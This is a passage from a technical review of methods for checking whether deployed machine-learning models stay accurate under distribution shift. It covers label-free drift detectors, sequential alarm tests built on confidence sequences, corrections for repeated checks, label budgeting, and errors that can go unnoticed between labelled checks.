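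These tests work with any model and assume little beyond independent draws. But their results don't measure lost accuracy, so an owner can't compare them with a safety margin. Suppose the share of hazy images rises from 20% to 21%, and the model is ten points less accurate on hazy images. Accuracy then falls by a tenth of a point. With 1,000 images on each side, a test at the 5% level that counts hazy images detects this change about 14% of the time. With 100,000 on each side, it detects the change almost every time, although the loss is still only a tenth of a point.

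In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and Subasri (2024) tested three drift detectors on artificial changes and on a real one, the arrival of COVID-19. They used a classifier that recognises 14 conditions and 239,235 chest X-rays taken before and after the change at a three-site hospital system in Mississauga, Ontario. Detection depended heavily on the sample size and on the features of the patients, and the classifier's performance was a poor guide to whether the data had changed. *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, another paper on chest X-rays, cites the study as evidence that signals from images and model outputs can react differently from overall performance. A drift alarm alone is therefore weak evidence that accuracy has fallen.

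### Estimating performance from reweighted confidence

Average confidence does have the right unit, but it needs an estimator that is calibrated on the target, and covariate shift can destroy that calibration. Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels*, therefore recalibrate the confidence for every new batch of data. Their method, PAPE, is designed for models with two classes and has three steps:

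1. Train a classifier on the pooled source and target inputs to estimate h(x), the probability that input x comes from the target. Give each source case the weight w(x) = (n_s/n_t) · h(x)/(1 − h(x)), where n_s and n_t are the sizes of the two samples.
2. On labelled source data, fit a curve that turns the model's score into the probability of the positive class, with each case counted according to its weight.
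3. Apply the curve to the scores of the target cases and average the resulting probabilities that the model's answers are right.

In the earlier haze example, hazy images made up half of the source images rated 0.8 and three quarters of the target images with that rating. The weighting counts each hazy source image three times as much as a clear one, so the curve assigns this rating a probability of 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.7 = 0.75, which is the true share of right answers for target images with that rating.

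Białek and colleagues prove that the error in estimated accuracy is at most the calibration error that remains on the target after the second step. PAPE can also estimate the number of false alarms and missed cases, which helps an owner who has set a separate margin for each. Like all importance weighting, it assumes pure covariate shift and a source that contains every kind of target input. The weights are harder to estimate when the inputs have many features, so PAPE is better suited to tables with a few dozen columns than to images.

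The main test used US census data, with five prediction tasks, 50 states and five types of model. After exclusions, 959 combinations remained. Białek and colleagues trained the models on data from 2015, fitted the estimators on 2016, and estimated accuracy for batches of 2,000 people from 2017 and 2018. They measured errors in standard errors of the accuracy of a batch that size. For a model with 80% accuracy, one standard error is about 0.9 percentage points. They ran a second test on eight datasets from TableShift, a benchmark whose shifts need not be covariate shifts. The table gives the average error of each estimate of accuracy:

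| Estimate | Census data | TableShift |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the source, assumed unchanged | 1.62 | 2.11 |
| Share above a confidence threshold | 1.58 | 1.94 |
| Average confidence, calibrated on the source | 1.08 | 1.79 |
| Importance weighting | 1.04 | 1.59 |
| PAPE | 0.97 | 1.52 |

Someone who knew the model's true accuracy would still be off by about 0.8, because accuracy measured on 2,000 people varies by chance. PAPE is therefore close to the best possible result on the census data, although plain calibrated confidence is not far behind. On TableShift, PAPE is still the most accurate method, but its error is almost twice that minimum. This figure is probably too favourable, because Białek and colleagues fitted the estimators there on labelled data from both the original and the shifted domains, which a user without target labels could not do.

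### Counting cases with a high estimated error

To estimate accuracy, a method needs calibrated probabilities. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) has a weaker requirement. It uses a second model that only has to rank most cases correctly from low error to high.

Amoukou and colleagues train this error estimator on labelled source data to predict how large the main model's error is on each input. They then use further labelled source data to choose two thresholds. A case is high-error if its true error is above the first threshold, and the method flags it if its estimated error is above the second. They try a grid of threshold pairs, keep those for which less than a fifth of the flagged cases have a low error, and choose the pair that catches the largest share of the high-error cases. In use, the method only counts how many cases it flags.

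Suppose it flags 15% of the source cases, made up of 12% with a high error and 3% with a low one. Some months later it flags 25% of the new cases. Subtracting the 3% that it flagged wrongly on the source leaves 22%, compared with 12% before. The method raises an alarm if this increase of ten points exceeds the user's tolerance plus an allowance for chance. (The allowance comes from confidence sequences, which are intervals that stay valid however often one looks at the data.)

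The subtraction is justified only under the paper's Assumption 4.1, which requires that wrongly flagged cases never make up a larger share of all the data seen so far in use than they did of the source data. Nobody can check this without labels, and a mild covariate shift is enough to violate it. For example, if the kind of case that the method flags becomes more common, and a fifth of the flagged cases still have a low error, the wrongly flagged share can grow from 3% to 5% of the data. The true increase in flagged high-error cases is then eight points, and a user with a tolerance of nine gets a false alarm. Amoukou and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption does not always hold exactly, but report only small violations in realistic settings.

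The assumption also protects only against false alarms. If the model starts to make large errors on inputs for which the error estimator predicts small errors, the method does not count those cases and can miss the shift even when the assumption holds.

To test the ranking, Amoukou and colleagues trained models on four datasets about house prices, bicycle hire, credit and health. They left most cases of one kind out of the training data, such as 80% of those above the median of some feature, and then gradually reintroduced them. The error estimators were weak, with an R-squared (the share of the variation in errors that they could predict) always below 0.3, but they still separated high errors from low ones fairly well. Usually, less than 25% of the cases flagged in use had a low error, though the share sometimes reached 40%. The method flagged between 40% and 90% of the high-error cases,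 depending on the quality of the estimator.

The counting method detected 83% of harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. A simpler method that averages the estimated errors detected 67%, and 41% of its alarms were false. These figures are not fully comparable because each method has its own definition of harm. When Amoukou and colleagues ran both methods with the true errors, the averaging method classed 1,218 of the 7,273 shifts as harmful and the counting method classed 2,971.

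Natural shifts were harder to detect. One test used models that predict whether someone earns more than $50,000, trained on 2014 data from one US state and applied to other states and years. The counting method detected 48% of the harmful shifts, and only 1.9% of its alarms were false. An alarm is therefore worth investigating, but the absence of one does not show that the model is still fit for use. The method's default assumption is that no harm has occurred, whereas the suitability filter's default is that it has.

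### Disagreement between models

Many different models can fit the same training data about equally well. They tend to give the same answers on inputs like those in the training data and may give different ones on unfamiliar inputs. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, use this for a method called D3M:

1. **Train.** The owner trains a neural network whose last layer produces a range of plausible scores for each class instead of a single score. The model's answer is the class with the highest average probability over this range.
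2. **Calibrate.** The owner draws many small samples of source inputs that the network has not been trained on. For each sample, D3M generates many alternative sets of answers from the range of scores and records the largest share of answers that differ from the model's own. This step needs no labels.
3. **Deploy.** D3M computes the same figure for a batch of target inputs and raises an alarm if it exceeds, for example, 90% of the figures recorded on the source.

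If the data have not changed, the alarm rate in this example is about 10% by construction. Unlike earlier methods based on disagreement, D3M does not need the training data once the model is in use, which helps when those data are medical records. Nguyen and colleagues prove that D3M detects harmful shifts without flagging harmless ones, under assumptions about the shift and the true labels.

D3M is more similar to a confidence check than its description suggests. The alternatives from the last layer mostly agreed with the model, so Nguyen and colleagues draw each alternative answer at random according to its probability. If the model's answer has a probability of 0.7, an alternative answer differs from it about 30% of the time. Apart from a temperature adjustment to the probabilities, the average disagreement is therefore close to one minus the average confidence, so D3M is likely to miss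 many shifts that leave confidence unchanged.

Nguyen and colleagues compared the methods on three shifts known to make models perform worse: heart disease records from a different hospital, tissue slides from a different hospital (the Camelyon17 dataset), and photographs from CIFAR-10.1, which was collected to resemble the CIFAR-10 test set. The table shows the share of harmful shifts each method detected from batches of 50 cases, at a nominal false alarm rate of 10%. Detectron is an earlier disagreement method that adjusts additional models during use and needs the training data.

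| Check | Heart disease | CIFAR-10.1 | Camelyon17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBSD (model outputs) | 46% | 12% | 87% |
| CTST (source or target?) | 98% | 4% | 59% |
| MMD-D (learned similarity) | 27% | 5% | 69% |
| Detectron | 82% | 83% | 96% |
| D3M | 69% | 74% | 99% |

On CIFAR-10.1, the two-sample tests did no better than raising alarms at random. The new photographs look much like the old ones, and a sample of 50 is too small to reveal a slight difference between the distributions. Yet models' predictions are less confident on the new photographs. Two-sample tests can therefore miss a harmful change, as well as react to a harmless one. On the heart disease records, where the inputs differ clearly, CTST did better than both disagreement methods.

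D3M's detection rate was also unstable on the heart disease records. It had a standard deviation of 33 percentage points across ten runs, and was lower with 20 cases (25%) than with 10 (38%). The quality of an owner's monitor may therefore depend on chance in training.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested D3M on hospital records, using a model that predicted whether patients in general internal medicine would die within 14 days. When they trained the model on data from before 2018 and applied it to later half-years, the shift was harmless. Performance hardly changed, and D3M raised fewer false alarms than the other methods. They then trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and tested it on data with increasing numbers of patients from other age groups. Performance fell clearly, and every method detected the change. These results support using D3M where frequent false alarms would exhaust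 the staff. But the change in age was probably also the larger change in the inputs, so the results do not fully show that D3M distinguishes harmful shifts from harmless ones of the same size.

### Population changes and pipeline faults

All these methods treat the recorded inputs as correct. But a fault in the data pipeline, the software that collects, joins and converts those inputs, can look like a change in the world.

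*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a music streaming service whose model predicts which subscribers will leave. Suppose recorded listening activity falls. If people are really listening less, more of them will leave. But if the software failed to match some users with their listening records and entered zero instead, those users are as active and loyal as before. The model receives low activity in both cases, and no test on the recorded activity alone can distinguish them.

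An estimate based on one explanation can be badly wrong under the other. Leest and colleagues compared two estimators of the model's F1 score, which combines the share of leavers that the model finds with the share of predicted leavers who really leave. Importance weighting assumes that the population has changed. Optimal transport matches new records to labelled old ones and carries the labels over, which fits a fault that changes the records but not the people. The table gives the average error on a scale from 0 to 1:

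| Cause of the fall in recorded activity | Performance assumed unchanged | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| People listen less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Half of the records get a false zero | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Importance weighting fails on the false zeros because it gives more weight to source users with zero activity. Those users really were inactive, and many of them left, so they are the wrong people to base the estimate on. In the recorded data, the fault is a concept shift, because the same record now corresponds to a different chance of leaving.

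Leest and colleagues separate the two causes with information outside the recorded inputs, such as logs that show which matches failed or how old a stored value is. If the logs show that the age field is missing in 60% of the new records, they delete it from the same share of labelled source records and fill the gap as the pipeline would. They then reweight the source records on columns the fault has not affected, to imitate the change in the population. They run the model on these altered records and compare its answers with the source labels to estimate current performance. They can also estimate how much repairing one fault would improve performance by leaving that fault out of the imitation.

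For faults that remove data from the streaming records, the error in estimated accuracy averaged 3.0 percentage points, compared with 4.9 for importance weighting and 13.5 for assuming no change. On TableShift, the errors were 1.7, 2.6 and 3.4 points. However, Leest and colleagues simulated all the faults, and the main experiments assumed that the owner had identified every one. The estimates became less accurate when four faults occurred at once and some were not identified.

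The size of a fault is a poor guide to the damage it does. In one simulated week, a large share of the records failed to match user profiles, but fixing this would have helped little. The most valuable repair was to a table of payment codes that had changed.

### Six kinds of change

The next table sets out what each check can detect. Some entries follow from how the checks work and have no experiment behind them.

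| Change | Two-sample test | PAPE | Count of high estimated errors | D3M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift that lowers confidence | Yes, with enough data, but harmless shifts too | Yes, if the source contains such inputs | Usually | Usually |
| Covariate shift with confident errors | Often on inputs, less often on outputs | Only if the source contains such inputs | Only if the source contains similar errors | Only if the alternative answers differ |
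| Label shift | Usually | Unreliable, and the direction may be wrong | Unreliable | Unreliable |
| Concept shift with unchanged inputs | No | No | No | No |
| Pipeline fault | Usually, but not its cause | Often misjudges the effect | Only if faulty records resemble high-error cases | Only if faulty records lower confidence |
| Change in a small subgroup | Only with a large sample | Hardly, in an overall average | Hardly, in an overall count | Hardly, in a small batch |

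The checks that try to measure harm fail on **confident errors**. Suppose solar farms begin to appear in the satellite images, the source data contains none, and the model labels them "parking lot" with a confidence of 0.95. PAPE has no labelled solar farms to give weight to. An error estimator trained on the source data has seen no examples of this mistake, and 95% of the alternative answers in D3M agree with the model. A two-sample test on the images may detect the change. It cannot determine whether the model classifies the new images correctly, but an alarm is a good reason to label some of them.

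**Label shift** can push a performance estimate in the wrong direction. In the earlier example with sports grounds and houses, label shift lowered accuracy from 90% to 82%, but PAPE, which assumes covariate shift, would estimate a rise to 95%. The model's errors on the source were all on grassy images, which became rarer in the target. An error estimator that flags grassy images would therefore flag fewer images, and D3M would find less disagreement, so neither would raise an alarm. A two-sample test would easily detect the change in the images. An owner who knows that label shift has occurred can correct for the new class frequencies.

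**Small subgroups** are hard to monitor because they barely affect an average. If a model is right on 50% of the images in one group and 90% of the others, growth of that group from 2% to 4% of all images lowers overall accuracy by only 0.8 points. A batch of 50 images would contain about one image from the group before the change and two after it. With 1,000 images from before and 1,000 from after, a test that counts images from this group would detect its growth more than 80% of the time, but the owner would have to know which group to count. Checking 20 groups with independent tests at the 5% level raises the chance of at least one false alarm to 64%.

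Amoukou and colleagues tested their method on a subgroup on which the model performed poorly, blond men in photographs of celebrities. However, within a few steps of the start of the shift, nearly every new photograph showed a blond man, so the experiment provides little evidence about subgroups that remain a small share of the data.

None of the four kinds of check can detect **concept shift** when the inputs are unchanged, because none of them depends on the target's true labels. The two-sample tests compare inputs or outputs, PAPE uses target inputs and scores together with source labels, the error estimator applies a fixed rule to the inputs, and D3M samples from the model's own probabilities. A D3M monitor set to 10% would still raise an alarm for about one batch in ten, whether accuracy had fallen by two points or by forty.

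Real concept shifts often come with some change in the inputs, and a check may react to that change, but perhaps too weakly to detect the shift. In the streaming example, Leest and colleagues followed a model over twelve weeks, with labels that arrived only after 37 days. Its performance fell sharply in week 8, and their method missed the fall even though it used the pipeline logs and corrected for changes in the population. The cause of the fall is unknown, but it occurred even without the simulated faults and coincided with a near doubling of the share of subscribers who left.

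## How often can checks be repeated, and how soon do they raise an alarm?

At a significance level of 5%, a clearance test wrongly passes a model just beyond the margin up to 5% of the time, even when the corrected margin m′ is exactly right. An owner who repeats the test 20 times on fresh, independent data has up to a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of clearing such a model at least once.

How much this matters depends on how long a clearance lasts. If each result applies only to the month of the test, the owner wrongly relies on the model in about one bad month out of 20, which is the error rate the owner accepted. But if the first SUITABLE result clears the model permanently, a user who keeps submitting new samples will probably get one eventually, even if the model is unsuitable.

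### Correcting repeated clearance tests

Pouget and colleagues suggest the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure for continuous monitoring, and the O'Brien-Fleming or Pocock method for a user who keeps adding data until the test reaches a decision. Their appendix gives a formula for each, but none of the three fully matches the standard version of its method.

Benjamini-Hochberg limits the false discovery rate, which here is the expected share of false clearances among all clearances. The owner sorts the p-values of all n tests from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank i whose p-value is at most (i/n) · 5%, and clears the model in every test up to that rank. The appendix gives the inequality but doesn't mention sorting the p-values. An owner who takes i to be a test's position in time would run the first of 20 tests at 0.25% and the last at 5%. A model just beyond the margin in all 20 would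 then have a 41% chance of at least one false clearance, compared with 5% with the correct procedure.

Even the proper procedure gives little protection in the case monitoring is meant for, when a good model later fails. If a model is clearly good for 18 months and then bad for two, the tiny p-values from the good months take the first 18 ranks. The limits for the two bad months are then 4.75% and 5%, almost as lenient as with no correction. Later tests can also undo earlier results. A p-value of 0.03 clears the model if it comes from the only test, but no longer does so after 19 more tests with larger p-values that all exceed their limits.

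The O'Brien-Fleming and Pocock methods limit the chance of even one false clearance over a planned number of looks at a growing sample. The table compares the printed formulas with the standard methods for five looks and a total of 5%:

| Look | O'Brien-Fleming, as printed | O'Brien-Fleming, standard | Pocock, as printed | Pocock, standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 0.005% | 1.0% | 1.7% |
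| 2 | 1.3% | 0.3% | 1.0% | 1.7% |
| 3 | 1.7% | 1.2% | 1.0% | 1.7% |
| 4 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 1.0% | 1.7% |
| 5 | 5.0% | 4.0% | 1.0% | 1.7% |

In the standard O'Brien-Fleming method, the test statistic at look k of n must exceed C√(n/k), with C ≈ 1.75 for five looks. The printed version tests the last look at the full 5% level, so the earlier looks push the total false-alarm rate above 5%. The printed formula belongs to a different correction, Holm-Šidák, which applies to sorted p-values. The printed Pocock level is 5% divided by the number of looks, which is the Bonferroni correction. This is safe but stricter than necessary, because successive looks share most of their data and so their errors tend to coincide.

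Both methods require the owner to fix the number of checks in advance and the target distribution to stay the same. They are better suited to deciding whether to adopt a model than to monitoring it for years. All these corrections account only for chance, so they don't help if the estimator is too optimistic on the target.

### Clearance tests and alarm tests

Monitoring over a long period usually reverses the burden of proof used in a clearance test. The default assumption becomes that the model is still good enough, rather than unfit, and the test limits false alarms instead of false clearances.

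With little data, neither test overturns its starting assumption. In the earlier example with 200 labels, the estimated target accuracy was 56% (interval 50% to 62%), and the lowest acceptable accuracy was 57%. On these data, a clearance test returns INCONCLUSIVE and an alarm test raises no alarm, even though the estimate is below the limit. The guarantee on false alarms does not prevent this, because even a monitor that never raises an alarm would satisfy it.

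The choice depends on which mistake is more serious. If a missed tumour is much worse than a day without the model, the owner should use the model only while it keeps passing new checks. If each alarm leads to expensive retraining, the owner may prefer to presume that the model is sound. An owner can also track both an upper and a lower limit for the target accuracy, and report "fit", "unfit" or "undecided".

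### An alarm that stays valid at every look

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, construct an alarm test that the owner can consult after every new label. It monitors the risk, which is the model's expected loss per case. If each wrong answer counts as a loss of 1, the risk is the error rate. The test has three steps:

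1. **Bound the source risk from above.** On labelled source data, the owner computes a value that the true source risk exceeds with a probability of at most 2.5%.
2. **Bound the running risk from below.** The running risk is the average risk over all target cases since monitoring began. After each new label, the owner updates a lower bound. The probability that this bound is *ever* too high is at most 2.5%.
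3. **Compare.** The test raises an alarm if the lower bound exceeds the upper bound from the first step plus a tolerance.

Suppose the model gets 38% of its source images wrong, the upper bound on that error rate is 40.5%, and the tolerance is five points. The alarm goes off when the lower bound on the running risk passes 45.5%. If both bounds are correct and the running risk is within the tolerance, the lower bound cannot get that high. A false alarm therefore requires at least one bound to fail, and the probability of that is at most 5%, however long the monitor runs.

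The second step needs a confidence sequence, a series of confidence bounds that are all correct at once with a stated probability. One way to construct it is to imagine someone betting on each new case that the model will be wrong, at odds that would be fair if the error rate were 40%. If the true rate is 40% or lower, a bettor who cannot borrow has at most a 1 in 40 chance of multiplying the original stake by 40, however long the betting goes on. If the stake grows 40-fold, the owner rules out 40% and every lower rate. The lower bound is the smallest error rate not yet ruled out.

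Ordinary confidence bounds lack this protection. Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated sequences of 1,000 observations and recomputed an ordinary 90% lower bound as data came in. The bound was soon wrong at some point in more than 10% of sequences, while the betting bound stayed within the 10% limit. This protection requires a wider interval. When applied to right and wrong answers, a formula in Shekhar and Ramdas (2023), *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences*, gives ±6.5 percentage points after 1,000 labels at the 95% level, compared with about ±3.1 for an ordinary interval designed for a single look.

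Monitoring still works if the target distribution keeps changing, provided the cases are independent. The betting bound assumes a constant risk, so Podkopaev and Ramdas use a different confidence sequence for a drifting target, one that covers the running risk. Labels can also arrive late or in batches. But the alarm covers only the kinds of cases that get labelled, so the owner still has to choose the cases to label at random.

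The same test can monitor prediction sets, with a loss of 1 whenever the set misses the true label. Podkopaev and Ramdas built sets for photographs with 90% coverage, treated a drop of more than five percentage points as harmful, and added three levels of artificial fog. Only the densest fog consistently reduced coverage by more than that. In another experiment, they distorted handwritten digits and allowed the error rate to rise by ten percentage points. The only distortion that consistently raised the alarm was moving the digits within the image, which is arguably the least harmful to the human eye.

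### Adding synthetic labels

This alarm uses only labelled cases. Zhang and colleagues replace the plain average of the losses with the prediction-powered estimate, which adds synthetic labels for unlabelled cases and corrects them with a few true labels. They build the same kind of confidence sequence around this estimate. The limit on false alarms holds however bad the synthetic labels are.

By default, each step of their experiments supplied one labelled and 15 unlabelled cases, and the total permitted probability of a false alarm was 25%. That is generous, and a stricter limit would delay every alarm. The table gives the approximate step of the alarm:

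| Monitored model | Synthetic labels from | True labels only | With synthetic labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier, growing noise | A larger image classifier | 800 | 760 |
| Image classifier, growing noise | The monitored model itself | 790 | 760 |
| Language model, harder questions | A stronger language model | 530 | 500 |

In the first row, the running risk passed the limit at step 600. Measured from that step, synthetic labels cut the delay before the alarm from 200 steps to 160, which saved 40 true labels but used about 11,400 unlabelled images. A method without any true labels raised no alarm during the experiment. The second row uses a squared loss that depends on the model's confidence, because checking a model's answers against its own labels would never find an error.

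For the third row, Zhang and colleagues monitored a small language model, Qwen2-VL-2B, on multiple-choice and similar questions, using a second language model to judge its answers. From step 200 they added questions that a larger model had failed to answer, and the running risk passed the limit at step 280. When the method adjusted its reliance on synthetic labels over time, a better judge brought the average alarm forward from step 509 (with the small Qwen2.5-VL-3B) to step 450 (with GPT-4.1). In repeated runs without a harmful shift, the share that had raised a false alarm stayed below the 15% target at every step.

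The third application was a simulated radio receiver that decodes symbols with a neural network. Its errors increase as the incoming signal's direction drifts from the one for which the receiver was set up. Each block contained 32 data symbols without labels and one pilot symbol, whose value is fixed in advance and can readily be used as a true label. The decoder supplied the synthetic labels. Here too, the alarm came earlier on average than with true labels alone.

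Synthetic labels shorten the delay before an alarm by less than the reduction in variance would suggest, because they also widen the range of the estimate. With full weight on the synthetic labels, the estimate can lie anywhere between −1 and 2 instead of between 0 and 1, and the confidence sequence has to allow for this. If a model has a 50% error rate against a limit of 42%, one true label arrives per step, and the lower bound has a 20% false alarm rate, the approximate delay formula of Zhang and colleagues gives a delay of about 152 steps with true labels alone. Adding 15 unlabelled cases per step, with a correlation of 0.8 between synthetic and true losses, cuts the variance by more than half. This would reduce the delay to 84 steps if the range stayed the same, but the wider range keeps it at 132. With a poor source of synthetic labels and a fixed weight, the alarm can even come later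 than with true labels alone.

Labels may also arrive only at some steps, for example every tenth. For the steps in between, Zhang and colleagues propose a lower bound on the risk that needs no labels. This bound depends on an unverifiable assumption about wrongly flagged cases, much like the one Amoukou and colleagues make. The extended method therefore loses the main advantage of the original.

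### Why an old average reacts slowly

Both alarms monitor the running risk, which includes every case since monitoring began, and a long good record can hide a recent failure. Suppose the error rate rises by ten points after 1,000 steps, and the tolerance is five. After t steps, the running risk is

10 · (t − 1,000)/t

points higher than on the source. This reaches five points at t = 2,000, so no alarm is due until the model has been unfit for 1,000 steps. If the rise comes after 10,000 good steps, the wait is another 10,000. A smaller rise takes much longer to show. With six points instead of ten, the running risk passes the tolerance only after step 6,000, or 5,000 steps after the change.

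The allowance for chance delays the alarm further. With one label per step and the formula behind the ±6.5 points above, the alarm for the ten-point rise should come at about step 5,000 if the owner knows the source error rate exactly. If the upper bound on the source error rate is 2.5 points too high, as it was with 1,000 source cases in a simulation by Podkopaev and Ramdas, the alarm moves to about step 14,000. Sharper confidence sequences would shorten the delay somewhat, but a larger labelled source set is a cheap way to shorten it, since the owner needs to collect the set only once.

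The same effect would make the detection times of Zhang and colleagues longer if the change came late in a long deployment. Their language model received harder questions after 200 steps, and its running risk passed the limit 80 steps later. If the harder questions raise the error rate by a constant amount, the running risk would take 800 steps to pass the limit when the same change comes after 2,000 steps. Zhang and colleagues say they target persistent degradation and leave sudden violations to other methods.

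One remedy is to restart the average every month. But each restart adds another chance of a false alarm, and twelve independent monitors at the 5% level have up to a 46% chance of at least one in a year. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a more thorough version, in which a new test starts at every step and the first to reject raises the alarm. This limits how often false alarms occur, but no longer limits the chance of ever having one. If each test has a 0.1% error rate, the average time to a false alarm is at least 1,000 steps.

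### Reading the data backwards

Shekhar and Ramdas turn this idea into a method that compares old data with recent data. A forward confidence sequence starts with the oldest case and estimates the original risk. At each step, the method also computes a backward confidence sequence, which gives intervals for the latest case, the latest two, the latest three and so on. With the stated probability, all of these intervals are correct at once. If the risk has never changed, the true value lies in all the backward and forward intervals, except with a small probability. The method raises an alarm as soon as no single value lies in all of them.

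The owner doesn't need to know when the change occurred. If the model started to fail 3,000 cases ago, the interval for the latest 3,000 cases uses only data from after the change and may rule out the old risk. Intervals for longer stretches also include older, better cases, but a value ruled out by a shorter stretch stays ruled out. For harmful shifts, the method needs only an upper bound from the forward sequence and a lower bound from the backward one. An owner can add a tolerance by waiting until the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than that amount.

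If each sequence has an error rate of α, the average time to a false alarm is at least 1/(2α) − 3/2 steps, or about 500 steps for α = 0.1%. The bound on the average delay between a real change and the alarm does not grow with the length of the good record, once that record is long enough to estimate the old risk. With a forward sequence alone, the bound grows roughly with the square root of that length.

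In the earlier example, suppose the owner knows the source error rate exactly and chooses α = 0.01%, so that false alarms come at least 5,000 steps apart on average. By the same formula as before, the latest cases would show a rise of more than five points about 3,000 steps after the ten-point change, whether that change came after 1,000 steps or 100,000. If it came after 100,000, the running risk would not even reach the tolerance for another 100,000 steps. If it came after 1,000, the two methods would take similar times, so backward sequences are mainly useful for models with a long good record.

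In theory, the delay is proportional to the inverse square of the size of the change, apart from slowly growing terms, so a change half as large takes about four times as long to detect. Shekhar and Ramdas found this pattern in simulations of five problems, including a two-class model whose risk rose after deployment. The method also estimates when the change began, which the owner can use to decide how far back to recheck the model's answers. This estimate was accurate in many of the simulations, but its accuracy is not guaranteed.

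### Choosing the interval between checks

An owner who sends a batch of cases to annotators at fixed intervals can work out the interval from four quantities:

- **Labels per check.** This number, n, depends on the smallest loss that a check should detect. Suppose the satellite model's accuracy falls from 62% to 52%, with a tolerance of five points and 3,000 source images. A single alarm test at the 5% level on 1,000 fresh target labels detects this about 87% of the time.
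- **Traffic.** With V new cases per day, it takes at least n/V days to collect n of them. At 200 images per day, 1,000 images take five days.
- **Label cost.** If a label costs c and the budget is B per day, the owner can afford a check every nc/B days. At $1.50 per label and $50 per day, that is every 30 days.
- **Tolerable delay.** A change just after one check shows up at the next one at the earliest, once annotators have finished. If they need seven days and the owner can tolerate 45, the interval can be at most 38 days.

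In this example, the owner can choose any interval from 30 to 38 days. If the tolerable delay were only 21 days, the interval could be at most 14 days, and the budget would have to be about $107 per day. With less money, the owner would have to accept a larger undetected loss. Halving the number of labels per check would halve the shortest affordable interval, but each check would miss more changes.

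Alarms from repeated checks also need a correction. To limit the chance of a false alarm to 5% over twelve monthly checks, the owner can test each at 5%/12 = 0.42%. The chance of detecting the ten-point fall at the first check then drops from 87% to 55%, rising to about 80% by the second. The backward sequence needed about 3,000 labels, or three months' worth, to detect the same fall. A short fixed schedule can detect a change sooner than a method that allows unlimited checks, but its false-alarm limit holds only if the owner doesn't add checks when a result looks suspicious.

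An owner who uses the corrected margin can run the suitability filter every day on unlabelled data, using the correction from the last labelled check. The interval between labelled checks then also determines how old that correction can become. A label-free alarm is a good reason to do the next labelled check early, provided the owner has reserved part of the error budget for extra checks. The absence of an alarm does not justify postponing a labelled check.

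## What risk remains when checks and margins are in place?

Between two labelled checks, a model can become worse without anyone noticing. The number of errors beyond what the user accepts is roughly

errors above tolerance = extra error rate × cases per day × days until someone acts,

where the extra error rate is the part of the rise that exceeds the tolerance.

### Harm between checks

The satellite model processes 200 images per day, with a tolerance of five points. If its accuracy falls from 62% to 52%, its error rate is five points above tolerance. If the fall comes just after a monthly check, the next check starts 30 days later and the annotators need another seven days. Even if that check detects the fall, the model will have made 0.05 × 200 × 37 = 370 errors above tolerance. A check that allows for twelve looks a year detects this fall only 55% of the time, and each miss adds 30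 days. Detection takes 1.8 checks on average, which raises the expected number of errors above tolerance to about 615.

Higher traffic increases the harm but not the number of labels each check needs. At 200,000 images per day, the 370 errors become 370,000, while a check still needs 1,000 labels, so daily checks would be worth their cost. They would cut the delay from 37 days to eight. Annotators take seven of those eight days, so the owner would then gain more from faster labelling than from more frequent checks.

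When the owner changes the model or its software, a gradual release also limits the harm. If the new version gets only 1% of the traffic until it passes a check, a fault does 1% of the damage it would do in a full release. A gradual release does not help when the world changes, because that affects all the traffic at once.

Errors within the tolerance can remain even when checks and margins are in place. An accuracy loss of 4.9 percentage points may never raise an alarm, but at 200 images per day it adds nearly 3,600 errors a year.

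### Averages that hide failing groups

If accuracy falls by 20 points on 5% of the traffic, overall accuracy falls by only one point, well within a five-point margin.

Experiments by Han and colleagues show how far an average can differ from its parts. The next table gives the coverage of prediction sets after six changes in the data, where the intended coverage is 90%. The last column uses a separate threshold for each class, and the other columns use a single threshold for all classes. All thresholds were set on source data.

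| Change in the data | Classes | Overall | Weakest tenth of classes | Worst class | Worst class, separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Videos of new people | 60 | 88.1% | 73.5% | 69.9% | 77.2% |
| New camera angle | 60 | 92.4% | 82.6% | 80.3% | 87.5% |
| New dataset and sensor | 5 | 50.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Distorted photographs | 100 | 83.8% | 56.4% | 38.7% | 66.9% |
| Clip art to real images | 65 | 98.1% | 81.5% | 19.2% | 86.4% |
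| Sketches to real images | 345 | 97.2% | 86.9% | 45.6% | 61.7% |

In the clip-art row, overall coverage is eight points above the intended level. An owner who watched only that figure would think the sets too generous and might shorten them, although the sets for one class contain the true label less than a fifth of the time. If the 65 classes are equally common, a class that is 71 points below the intended level lowers the average by only 1.1 points. (The worst of 65 classes always looks somewhat worse than it is, because of chance. But even with only 20 images in a class, chance would practically never turn 90% into 19%.)

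Separate thresholds repaired most of this failure, at the price of sets that were twice as large on average.

Labelling cases from each group that matters and testing the groups separately is more reliable, though it leaves out any group that nobody has thought of. A random sample of 1,000 images contains about 50 from a group that makes up 5% of the traffic. If the group's accuracy falls from 62% to 42%, a test at the 5% level on those 50 images detects the drop more than 80% of the time. With 20 such groups, and a correction that keeps the total rate of false alarms at 5%, the detection rate falls to roughly one half. The owner can raise it by drawing more cases from each group, which is easy when the log records the group, such as a region or a hospital, but harder when the group is a true class, which is not in the log.

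### Failures too rare to appear in a sample

Some failures are so severe that even a very low rate matters. If such a failure has probability p in each case, the probability of seeing none in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. This equals 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. An owner who finds no failure in n randomly chosen cases can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is at most about 3/n.

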